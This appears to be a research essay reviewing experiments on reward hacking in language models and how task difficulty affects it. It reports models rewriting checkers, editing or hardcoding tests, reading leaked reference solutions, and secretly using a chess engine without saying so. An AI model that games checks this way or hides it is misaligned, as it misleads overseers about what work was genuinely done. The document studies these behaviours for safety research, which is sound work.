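A model uses the same weights for every task, so what it learns on one affects how it attempts others. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes how, in ordinary reasoning, models carry strategies over from problems they solve easily to other problems. In the same way, a model could carry an exploit from hard tasks to easy ones, and honest habits from easy tasks to hard ones.

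In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution. A loophole let the model replace the real tests by defining that function itself.

Before training, the model solved about 20% of the training problems and attempted the exploit in 0.09% of its answers. With 256 answers per training step, that is about one attempt every four steps. Yet in every run, hacks outnumbered correct answers within about 80 to 100 steps.

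If each problem had these average rates, the one-task equation would predict the opposite, because genuine solutions started out about two hundred times as likely as the exploit. But the average probably includes many problems that the model never solved. The same fake run_tests() also works on every problem, while a genuine solution needs a new program each time, so passing with the exploit on one problem can make it more likely on all of them.

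The trained models' behaviour fits this explanation. They hacked on about 79% of test problems, and on another 14% they wrote a correct solution but replaced the tests anyway, which gained them nothing. Hacking that starts on hard problems during training may therefore show up on easy ones afterwards, which would make any link between difficulty and hacking harder to see in the finished model.

### Making the real solution harder

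Researchers who want to study hacking often pick hard problems to provoke it. *Steering RL Training* excluded every problem that the model solved in all 16 attempts, because the problems had to be difficult enough "to induce reward hacking within a reasonable number of steps." For their mathematics experiments, Wang and colleagues kept only problems that were hard for another model, so that their own models would explore the loopholes.

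For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic also selected problems that were hard to solve honestly. This helped the model learn hacks faster, though an appendix shows that the selection was not required. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes the extreme case, a training set of 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A correct program fails these tests, so *p* is close to zero by design.

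Prime Intellect varied the difficulty more directly. Llama 3.2 1B had to write a short text that met up to nine requirements, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences. The researchers secretly added a reward for the word "silver" and changed how many requirements counted and how they were combined:

| What the task score required | Task score during training | Steps until half the texts had "silver" |
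|---|---|---|
| Meeting every requirement | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Meeting the easiest requirement | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Meeting any one requirement | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking increased fastest on the task the model could not do and slowest on the two moderately difficult tasks. Prime Intellect attributes this to competition between the task score and the hidden reward in shaping the model. When every text in a group gets the same task score, only the hidden reward for "silver" ranks one text above another.

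In another run, the researchers banned the letter "v", so any text containing "silver" broke a rule. The ban encouraged hacking instead of preventing it. According to Prime Intellect, it made the task score harder to raise and left the hidden reward as the easier way to improve.

The result for hard tasks supports the argument that models learn exploits when they cannot earn the score honestly. The result for easy tasks may not carry over to ordinary graders. In this experiment, the hidden reward was added to the task score, so a model that had mastered the task could still increase its reward by adding "silver". With a pass-or-fail grader, an exploit adds nothing to the score of a solution that already passes.

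The difference between moderate and easy tasks is also uncertain. The two moderate settings are 19 steps apart, while the faster of them is only seven steps slower than one of the easy settings. The settings differ in more than difficulty, since only some give partial credit.

### Making the exploit harder

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems but varied the exploit. Each prompt contained a hint that gave away the answer after zero, one, two or three steps of calculation. For example, an answer of 12 might appear as 3 × 3 + 3.

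When the hint gave the answer directly, the model earned nearly the full reward within a few training steps. Each additional step in the hint slowed learning, but the model ended close to full reward with every version. The equations predict this if a more complicated hint lowers *e* at the start but still leaves it above *p*.

Wang and colleagues say the result supports the idea that a model hacks when the exploit is easier than the task. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the model learned to use every hint. A stronger test would include easy problems with hints that take more work to use than the problems take to solve, and would check whether the model ignores those hints.

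The TRACE detection method scores a model's effort by cutting off its reasoning at different points and forcing it to answer. The score is the area under the curve of average reward at each cut-off against the share of the reasoning the model kept.

TRACE scores an answer by how early in its reasoning the model can earn the reward. The score is about 0.9 if the model needs only 10% of its reasoning, and about 0.1 if it needs 90%. TRACE flags the answer as a hack if the score is above the same model's average before training.

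TRACE measures the effort of using an exploit, but not the effort of finding it. A model can also get a high TRACE score without hacking if it writes far more than it needs to on an easy problem. Comparing effort across easy and hard tasks would therefore require a baseline for each level of difficulty.

### Countdown-Code

In most training tasks, it is difficult to tell a hack from a real solution automatically. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a number game where the difference is easy to check. The model must combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, it can make 57 from 6, 10, 83 and 96 with 83 − (10 + 96 ÷ 6).

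The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with the function that checks the answer. It returns edited versions of both, and its reward in training depends mainly on whether the returned check passes. The researchers also test the answer against the original numbers and target. They count an attempt as a hack if it passes the returned check but fails their own test.

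Two of the trained models failed to solve the example above. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the checking function to accept any answer. Qwen2.5-3B changed the target from 57 to 175, which it could reach with 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

#### Seeding the exploit

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the others got better at the game.

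The researchers then added a common preliminary stage, in which models learn by imitating a stronger model's solutions. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct answer. The check could not filter these out, since a successful hack passes it.

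After imitating these solutions, the models still almost never hacked. Reinforcement learning then raised the hack rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B to peaks of 80–90%, although neither had learned to hack without first imitating the solutions. Hack rates stayed near zero for Llama 3.1 8B and below 20% for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B.

This fits the account of rare exploits. If a model copied the hacks as often as it saw them, about 9% of this experiment's groups of eight would contain at least one, which is often enough for training to reinforce it. But some models resisted, so the starting rate in the examples does not by itself determine whether a model learns to hack.

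To test the effect of the starting rate separately, Khalifa and colleagues gave three small models 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Models given 5% hacks were the slowest to start hacking. Llama 3.2 3B reached a hack rate of about 80% at all three percentages. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% when 5% of its examples were hacks, and at roughly 50% when 10% or 20% were. When the researchers removed all hacks from the examples given to Qwen2.5-7B, it barely hacked during reinforcement learning.

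The examples also influenced which exploit became dominant. Qwen2.5-7B, which had imitated o4-mini, almost always rewrote the checking function, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. The equation for *e* and *p* also applies to two competing exploits, and it predicts that a model will specialise in one of them.

Khalifa and colleagues greatly reduced hacking by lowering the reward for it. They cut the reward for a hack by a quarter, a half or three quarters, and each cut brought the hack rate of Qwen2.5-7B below 20% while its genuine performance kept improving. On a problem the model never solves, a hack that earns even a quarter of the original reward is still better than failing, so hacks should persist there. The results do not show whether the remaining hacks were on such problems.

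#### When hacking starts

For Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hacking rose sharply when genuine performance stopped improving. One would expect this if the models had learned to solve the problems within their reach and exploits were the main way left to raise the score. For Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, hacking rose sharply as genuine performance fell. The fall is harder to interpret because an attempt that hacks cannot also count as a genuine success, so once most attempts pass, more hacking has to mean fewer genuine solutions.

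Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, observed a longer gap between the peak in the genuine pass rate and the start of sustained hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming-contest problems with an incomplete set of tests and three loopholes. The genuine pass rate peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%. Sustained hacking, which they defined as a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began near step 164.

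In between, programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the full ones became more common. The model's genuine performance therefore began to fall before hacking was widespread, though hacking below the 25% threshold may have contributed. Around step 103, the model also got better at explaining how a given program exploited the tests. Neither study breaks down hacking by problem difficulty, so the timing is only indirect evidence that hacking began on problems the models could not solve.

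#### Hacking on other programming tasks

Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval and the harder LeetCode collection. The models could see up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. A language model judged whether a solution was a hack, such as a program that returned the expected answers to the visible tests. The rates below are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests:

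| Model | HumanEval, before training | HumanEval, after training | LeetCode, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | Not given | 17% | 10% |

After learning to tamper with a number game, the models hardcoded answers to programming problems, so they had learned something broader than a single trick. This does not show whether such habits last.

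The lower hacking rates on LeetCode count against the simple forecast that harder tasks lead to more hacking. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the ratio of hacks to other passing solutions was about a sixth as high on LeetCode as on the other set. If the exploit were equally easy on both sets, the ratio should have been higher on LeetCode, where other passes are rarer. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that LeetCode's difficulty also makes the hacks harder to carry out. In the cost model, that would mean the exploit cost rose with difficulty at least as fast as the solution cost. But the two sets differ in more than difficulty, and LeetCode may simply resemble the number game less.

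## What happens when tasks get harder and the exploit stays the same

In June 2025 METR compared how often OpenAI's o3 hacked on two collections of tasks. It hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, which consists mainly of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The research tasks tend to be harder, which could explain the gap, but METR named other possible causes. On RE-Bench o3 could read the code that scored its work, which makes exploits easier to find. The scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools, may also have contributed.

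A small rerun suggests that these causes are not the whole explanation. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, o3 hacked in all ten attempts at a single RE-Bench task, which involved optimising a training run. Clearer instructions did not help, but an instruction with more detail about the situation cut the hacks to three in ten. The task was still just as hard and the exploit just as easy, so in the cost model the new instruction would have to increase o3's aversion to the exploit.

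METR has since reported the same general pattern across more models. According to its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. METR also counted how many apparently successful runs on long tasks involved cheating. The share of successes that involve cheating will rise as tasks get harder even if the hack rate stays the same. Suppose a model hacks in 5% of its attempts at every task, and every hack passes. If it genuinely solves 80% of tasks, hacks make up 5 of every 85 passes, or 6%, but if it genuinely solves only 5%, they make up half.

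A better test of the cost argument counts hacks as a share of all attempts, and makes the task harder without touching the exploit.

### Standard and hard versions of the same task

Thaman built the Reward Hacking Benchmark with this comparison in mind. Its four families of tasks are processing a dataset and training a model on it, tracing a fault through logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps, and a model can attempt a step on its own or as part of a chain. Thirteen models attempted ten instances of each family, and Thaman used a set of fixed rules to search the logs of these runs for exploits. Thaman found three false alarms in a hand check of 50 flagged runs, and no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs.

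Every step has a standard and a hard version. The hard version can have two to ten times as much data, less time and memory, and stricter rules for the output. Thaman describes the available exploits as unchanged. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. These are the hack rates for seven of the 13 models:

| Model | Standard | Hard | Rise in points | Hard ÷ standard |
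|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 8.4 | 1.6 |

All 13 models hacked more often on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, and the average rate roughly doubled, from 4.6% to 9.2%. The models that already hacked most had the largest increases in percentage points, while those that had rarely hacked had the largest proportional increases. Both patterns fit a simple formula in which each model's hard rate is 1.5 times its standard rate plus 2 percentage points, accurate to within about 1.2 points. Harder tasks therefore hardly changed the order of the models. o3 hacked about ten times as often on the standard tasks as Claude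 Opus 4.5 did on the hard ones.

The increases for models that started near zero are not statistically significant on their own. If the hard rate for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from about 240 attempted steps (ten instances of four families with six steps each), 1.2% is about three hacks. Thaman relies instead on the pattern across models. If difficulty made no difference and each model's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all 13 rising would be about 1 in 8,000.

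That calculation makes chance an unlikely explanation for the rise, but it does not show that the extra work caused it. All the models faced the same kinds of hard task, so anything else in those tasks that encouraged hacking would have raised all their rates.

One candidate is the decoys, which are more numerous in the hard versions. When describing how to lock down the environment, Thaman groups decoys with cached answers as material an agent could use to get around the task. If the added decoys can be used this way, the hard versions contain more exploitable material as well as more work.

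Time pressure is another possible cause of cheating. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's description of its made-up pipeline results, for example, was "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints." In the cost model, a tighter time limit also makes a task harder, because it shrinks the budget and so lowers the level of difficulty the model can handle. But a developer would want to know whether the time limit or the task itself leads to the cheating, because relaxing a deadline is much easier than simplifying a task.

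The figures of 12 and 23 calls probably understate how much harder the real solution became, because they cover only honest runs that succeeded and leave out the calls made in failed runs. If the success rate fell from 80% to 60%, for example, the total number of calls per success would rise from 15 to 38, assuming failed runs are as long as successful ones.

### When a model cannot check its own work

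Thaman also joined the steps into chains of up to seven, where each step needs the previous step's output. In the log family, the model first finds the time window of a fault, then the requests inside that window, then the data belonging to those requests. The grader recomputes each result, so it rejects a made-up file even if the format is right.

Hacking was more common in longer chains, which take more work, but the rate didn't rise steadily. It was low for chains of one or two steps and moderate for three or four. It jumped at five, then levelled off or fell slightly. Neither the extra work nor the extra opportunities to hack in a longer chain should alone produce this pattern. If a model had a 2% chance of hacking at each step, the share of chains with a hack would rise smoothly from 7.8% at four steps to 9.6% at five and 13.2% at seven.

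Thaman's explanation is that the fifth step is the first that the model cannot check itself. In the first four steps, the model can compare counts or test its output against a published format. In the fifth, the grader uses data the model never sees. It may run the model's program on new inputs or measure the program's memory use.

When a model can no longer check its work, its solutions become less reliable, and extra effort doesn't fix that. Suppose each program it writes has a 70% chance of being correct. If the model can test its programs, it can discard the failures, and three tries give it a 97% chance of having a correct one. Without tests, it doesn't know which program to submit, so its chance stays at 70% however many it writes. This uncertainty raises the cost of a real solution even if each attempt takes no longer than before.

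However, the exploit should also be less reliable at this step, because the grader recomputes the answer and invented figures will usually fail. Thaman counts exploits whether or not they earn the score. If models do hack more here because of the hidden checks, they are acting on a prediction of what an exploit will achieve, and that prediction may be wrong.

The jump rests on little data. Each of the 13 models attempted five chains of each length, for a total of 65 chains per length. The average hack rate at length five was 8.1%, or about five chains. That is roughly one chain for each of the four families, too few to establish that the jump occurs in all of them.

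A second set of chains makes it harder to attribute the jump in hacking at length five to hidden checks. Thaman built these chains from 12 small tasks, such as validating dates or counting functions in a program, none of which has a step that depends on hidden data. Thaman reports the same general trend at lower rates (2.3% at length five). If hacking also jumps at length five in these chains, hidden checks cannot be the reason. A direct test would keep the chain length fixed and move the hidden check to an earlier step.

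### Games with adjustable difficulty

Games avoid some of these problems, because a designer can change a single number and leave the rest alone. Roth and colleagues used three games with five levels of difficulty each:

| Game | What changes | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Guesses allowed | 6 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks to move | 3 | 7 |
| 15-puzzle | Random moves used to scramble the board | 5 | 50 |

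In each game, the model could cheat by reading a hidden file with the solution or using a planted bug. Five models played every version ten times, for 750 games in all. For most models and games, the hack rate rose with each increase in difficulty.

Wordle is the cleanest of the three tests. The player has to find a secret five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. Allowing fewer guesses lowers the chance of winning honestly without making each guess harder. The exploit works as well as before, because opening a file does not use up a guess and a model that has read the answer needs only one. Even a model that uses the planted bug, which fills out a short guess with letters from the secret word, needs at most two guesses, one to reveal the letters and one to enter the word.

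In the Tower of Hanoi, the exploits get harder too. Going from three disks to seven lengthens the shortest honest solution from 7 moves to 127, and the route through the bug from 5 to 13. The hidden file contains the shortest honest sequence, so a model that copies it for seven disks still has to make all 127 moves and saves only the planning. The experiment therefore changes the gap in effort between exploiting and solving, rather than the effort of solving alone.

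With ten games in each combination, a single hack rate can be quite inaccurate. Its standard error is up to 16 percentage points, and one more or one fewer hack changes it by ten. The better evidence is that the rates repeatedly changed in the same direction. Hacking rose in Wordle when the model had less room for error and in the Tower of Hanoi when it had more work to do, which is stronger evidence than a similar trend in only one of them.

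Roth and colleagues published a model's reasoning in a two-guess game of Wordle. Before making a guess, the model read the game's source code, where it noted the two-guess limit and found the bug. It decided to use the bug and then also searched for a file with the answer. In Gui's study, models usually got stuck before they cheated. The Wordle model did not have to get stuck first, because it could already see from the rules that the game would be hard. A model may therefore respond to how difficult a task looks as well as to how difficult it proves.

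### Terminal tasks sorted by solving time

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the same method to 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of practical command-line jobs such as recovering a database or compiling old software. These tasks are closer than a word game to most of what agents do at work. Each task's file system included a folder called "admin" that held the reference solution, the tests, and a note explaining that the files were there to validate the benchmark. The system recorded every time an agent opened one of these files.

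The effort of finding the exploit stays nearly constant because the folder has the same name in every task. Roth and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty, using the average time that successful agents took when the prompt told them not to read the folder. The 40 easy tasks took up to five minutes and the 27 medium tasks took five to 15 minutes. The remaining 22 tasks were hard, including some that no agent solved.

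Five agents then attempted the tasks with a general warning that the environment might contain a vulnerability they should avoid. They opened the planted files in 113 of 434 completed runs (26%), and more often on harder tasks.

The time a solution takes can become a factor partway through a task, as in one published trace from another set of runs. Claude Opus 5 was trying to recover the password of an encrypted archive by testing a long list of common passwords. It worked out that this would take hours, so it opened the reference solution to see its method. In its reasoning, it distinguished between copying the method and copying the answer. The reference method tried short numeric passwords, which was much faster.

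Such mid-task changes of plan were probably not typical. Half of the first hacks came within the first quarter of a run, and most came within the first half. Many agents may have listed the files at the start, noticed the folder and looked inside. Since opening a file counts as a hack, some of these agents may only have been curious. The early timing also weakens the alternative explanation that agents hack more on long tasks only because they have more time to come across the folder.

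The trend has other possible explanations. Running time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The hard group includes compiling a large program and training an image classifier, which can take a computer a long time without being very difficult for the agent. The groups also contain different tasks, so the leaked solutions may be more useful in some groups than in others. A short script that produces the answer at once is more useful than one that starts an hour of training.

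One agent can also skew the average. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for 52 of the 113 hacks. It opened the files in 60% of its runs, compared with 12% to 25% for the other four. The average could show a clear rise even if only Gemini hacked more on hard tasks.

### Making the honest work easier

If harder tasks lead to more hacking, easier ones should lead to less. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tests this. Seven agents had to build models that predict a number or a label from a table of data, and they could score their predictions on a public test set any number of times. The researchers kept a second test set hidden and planted a shortcut that raises the score only on the public one.

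In one task, each row of the table belongs to a source, such as a user or a device, and the same sources appear in the training data and the public test. Part of the target value depends on the source and cannot be worked out from the other columns. The intended solution is to learn how the columns relate to the target, but an agent can instead look up the average target value for the same source in the training data. In a second task, the training rows include near-copies of the test rows, so an agent can copy their values. The third task has random labels, so it has no honest solution.

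The researchers ran each task with 100, 10,000 and 100,000 rows. With 100 rows, an agent has 80 for training and must estimate the effect of 50 columns from them, which is very difficult. With 80,000 training rows it is easy. Two language models judged whether each submission was a hack:

| Rows | Hack rate, all tasks together |
|---|---|
| 100 | 70.7% |
| 10,000 | 52.7% |
| 100,000 | 47.9% |

Prasad and colleagues suggest that agents hack less with more data because the real relationship becomes easier to find. This pattern does not hold in the task with shared sources, which they take as a sign that agents keep using a shortcut when it is still the easiest way to get a high score.

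Table size can also change how much work a shortcut takes, which may explain the exception. An agent looking up a source needs only the column that identifies it, so extra rows add little work. To find near-copies by direct comparison, the agent has to compare every test row with every training row, which takes 1,600 comparisons with the smallest table and 1.6 billion with the largest. In the task with near-copies, more data makes the honest solution easier and the exploit harder, so the effects of these two changes can't be separated.

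Part of the fall could also come from the judging. The judges' instructions allowed them to count a clean program as a hack if it scored much better on the public test than on the hidden one. Small test sets can produce such gaps by luck, and when the table has 100 rows, the public test has only 20. In the task with random labels, where every model's true accuracy is 50%, an agent that tried ten unrelated models and kept the best could expect to score about 67% on 20 rows, but less than 51% on the 20,000 test rows of the largest table.

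In the first two tasks, the shortcut always gets a better public score than the honest solution, however many rows the agent has, because it recovers a part of the target that can't be predicted from the columns. An agent told to get the best score it can therefore has a reason to use the shortcut even when the honest work is trivial. This may be why nearly half of the runs still ended in a hack at the largest size. Difficulty might have a larger effect if the agent only had to reach a pass mark.

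### Hard for which model

If models cheat because an exploit takes less effort than a real solution, cheating should depend on how hard a task is for the particular model. In most of these experiments, though, the designer set the same difficulty for all models. This matters less in Wordle, where two guesses give any player too little information. But a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi is easy for a model that knows the standard procedure and can carry it out without mistakes, and hard for one that loses track of the disks.

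In Thaman's results, weaker models did not show a larger rise in hacking on the hard versions of the tasks. We would expect a larger rise if the hard versions pushed models towards the limits of their ability, because weaker models would reach those limits first. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the reported success rate and the rise in the hack rate was only about 0.13. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 both succeeded on about 88% of tasks, but the hack rate rose by 1.2 points for one and 7.8 for the other.

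This is weak evidence against the argument, because the success rates include runs in which the model hacked, and the models differ in how readily they use an exploit. Those differences are large enough to hide an effect of ability. Measuring the effect of difficulty requires comparing, for each model, the tasks it can solve with those it cannot.

The Terminal Bench runs would allow this kind of comparison. Three of the five agents never read the folder when the prompt forbade it, so those runs show which tasks each of the three can solve honestly. The same agents also attempted the same tasks with only the general warning. One could check whether each agent, given only that warning, opened the folder more often on tasks it had failed under the ban than on tasks it had solved. The division into solved and failed tasks would be rough, since each task was run only once per prompt and an agent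 sometimes fails a task it can usually do. But the exploit would be the same in both groups, and difficulty would be judged by each agent's own results. Roth and colleagues have published all 2,225 traces.

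## Whether hacking keeps rising on tasks far out of reach

The tasks a model cannot solve range from bugs it comes within one line of fixing to jobs no programmer could do. The moving-edge forecast is that most hacking happens on tasks *just* beyond a model's ability, which implies that hacking falls again on much harder tasks.

### A hump or a plateau

In most of the experiments with adjustable difficulty, the model's hack rate rose as tasks got moderately harder. Beyond that, the rate could peak near the edge of the model's ability and then fall, forming a hump when plotted against difficulty, or it could stay high on everything the model cannot solve, forming a plateau.

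The cost model predicts that as tasks get harder, hacking will rise and then fall if the exploit also gets harder, or rise and then level off if it doesn't. Hacking could also fall because the model gives up. A model that nearly solved a task has reason to try again, but one facing an obviously hopeless task may report that something is wrong.

The genuine solve rate cannot show whether a model hacks less on hopeless tasks than on tasks slightly out of reach, because it is zero on both. Suppose one model hacks on 40% of its attempts at tasks slightly out of reach and 4% of its attempts at hopeless ones, and another model hacks on 22% of both. On a test with equal numbers of each kind of task, both models have a hack rate of 22%. To tell them apart, a researcher needs another measure of difficulty, such as how long each task takes a skilled person.

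### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built coding tasks that no honest solution can pass. They took 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of algorithmic puzzles, and 349 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests in one of two ways:

- The one-off version changes one expected answer. In one puzzle, a function counts certain integers between 10 and 20. The correct count is 2, but the altered test demands 3.
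- The conflicting version keeps the correct test and adds another that demands a different answer for the same input.

A program that follows the task description fails these tests, so Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating. For the SWE-bench tasks, they ran the altered tests on the official fix and on the unrepaired code, and discarded any task where either passed. In the prompt, they told models not to modify the tests and to stop if they found a flawed one. Models could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed.

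OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated at very different rates across the four sets:

| Source of the tasks | One-off | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 76% | 54% |
| LiveCodeBench | 2.9% | 1% |

None of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks had a genuine solution. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on them 50% of the time and o3 49%, and the average over all the models tested was 38%. These rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that cheating peaks near the edge of a model's ability and quickly drops to zero beyond it.

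GPT-5's lower cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks fits the idea that models cheat less when cheating takes more work. A model can pass one wrong test with ordinary code that returns the wrong answer, but to pass two contradictory tests, it has to edit them or write code that behaves differently each time. In one task, a test required the same error code to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 wrote a class whose values count as equal to any string. But a contradiction is also easier to notice than a single wrong number, so GPT-5 may have cheated less because it noticed the problem and stopped more often.

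The gap between SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench is even harder to interpret. On SWE-bench, models had tools and could edit the test files. On LiveCodeBench, they could only submit a function, and the tests were in the prompt, where a flaw is easier to spot.

More capable models generally cheated more. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The comparison partly measures skill at cheating, because a model that tries to cheat but fails the tests counts as not having cheated.

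### Cheating on harder impossible tasks

Zhong and colleagues also grouped the impossible SWE-bench tasks by how difficult the original tasks were. Models cheated more often on the impossible version when the original was easier. This is the most direct evidence that cheating eventually declines as tasks get harder, because a genuine solution is impossible in every group while the difficulty of the surrounding work varies.

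Their explanation is that a model may have to understand the code and the task even to cheat. For example, a model that writes a special case for the altered test still has to pass all the other tests. Suppose it tries this half the time, and gets the rest of the program right 80% of the time on easy tasks and 20% of the time on hard ones. It will pass 40% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, although it tries to cheat equally often on both. The fall may therefore be in successful cheating rather than in attempts to cheat.

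If this explanation is right, the fall should be smaller for models that cheat by editing the tests, since a model that can edit one test can edit all of them. Test editing made up over 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. The published result averages over all models, so it does not test this prediction. If hacks are harder to carry out on LeetCode, that would similarly explain the lower hack rates Khalifa and colleagues found there.

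The turn limit could also contribute to the fall in hacking. Models had at most 50 turns on SWE-bench, and a model that uses most of them exploring a large codebase has fewer left for cheating. The experiment also can't show where hacking peaks, because it compares impossible tasks only with each other.

### When a model can stop

How often a model cheats on an impossible task depends heavily on its instructions. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The loosest instructed models to follow the specification and pass all the tests without modifying them. A slightly stricter one left out the instruction to pass the tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with either prompt. The strictest instructed models to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and with it GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. Scores on the original, solvable problems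 showed no statistically significant difference between prompts.

Stricter wording helped less on SWE-bench. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 55% to 50%. One reason may be that the models had no real way to stop, since the system reported the failures after each unsuccessful submission and continued the run. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate modestly, from 33% to 38%.

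Giving models a real way to stop made a much larger difference for some of them. Zhong and colleagues told models to submit a phrase asking for human help if they found an error in the task, which ended the run at once. GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. The tasks were still impossible and the exploits just as easy, so whether the hack rate falls on hopeless tasks depends partly on whether the model can do anything besides pass or fail.

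Anthropic runs its own tests with impossible tasks and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. *Reward Hacking* summarises those in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, and longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* gives the figures for that model. These are the hack rates on impossible coding problems:

| Model | No added instruction | Told not to hack |
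|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model when it appeared in April 2026, so its lower rate without the instruction goes against the pattern that stronger models cheat more. But the difference may be chance. All six rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts each. If so, 45% and 37.5% are only three hacks apart, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are ten apart when told not to hack.

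Anthropic also tested impossible tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. Mythos Preview hacked in 13.3% of attempts with a neutral prompt and 3.8% when told not to, while Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6% when given the same instruction. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but the table of contents of its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists no section on impossible tasks.

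### Chess against an engine

A model can also face a task that is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told models to beat a strong chess engine. Some models replaced the engine with a dummy program. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1 often hacked without encouragement, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hacked only after being told that normal play would not work. Those two models' behavior fits a plateau in hacking better than it fits a model giving up.

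Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a more recent chess experiment by Dean Valentine with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to the prompt, the test would evaluate "your ability to play chess" and measure Astra's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. Only wins counted toward the score. Astra used the chess engine Stockfish to choose its moves in all 20 games. It won 19 and drew one, and it never mentioned Stockfish in its final output.

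Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition that required the judgments and decisions to come from Astra's own thinking but did not mention engines or tools. Astra read it at the start of all five games, played without the engine and lost every time.

After trying 41 wordings, Hoang ran the five most promising in ten new games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" cut engine use to one game in ten. Three of the four short definitions cut it to zero, and the fourth, "Your own knowledge", left it at three in ten. Because these counts come from new games, the low rates are not just the luckiest results from the search.

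Hoang argues that Astra may have misunderstood the task, since a model trained to use tools could reasonably count the tools on its machine as part of its ability. However, the prompt listed Python and a chess library among the available tools but no engine, and a test of chess ability normally implies that the player chooses the moves. Astra's silence about the engine could be concealment, or it could mean that Astra saw nothing unusual to report.

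Using the engine was a hack whether or not Astra thought engines were allowed, because it defeated the purpose of the test. If Astra thought they were allowed, it had no reason to avoid using one, so the 20 games show little about its aversion to breaking a rule it understands. If it knew they weren't allowed, it was willing to break the rule until the definition made it obey.

The rewording is also of limited use as a remedy. In a comment on Hoang's post, Brendan Long points out that Hoang could try many phrasings and see which one worked, while someone who uses AI for real work needs to know beforehand that the model will do what they intend.

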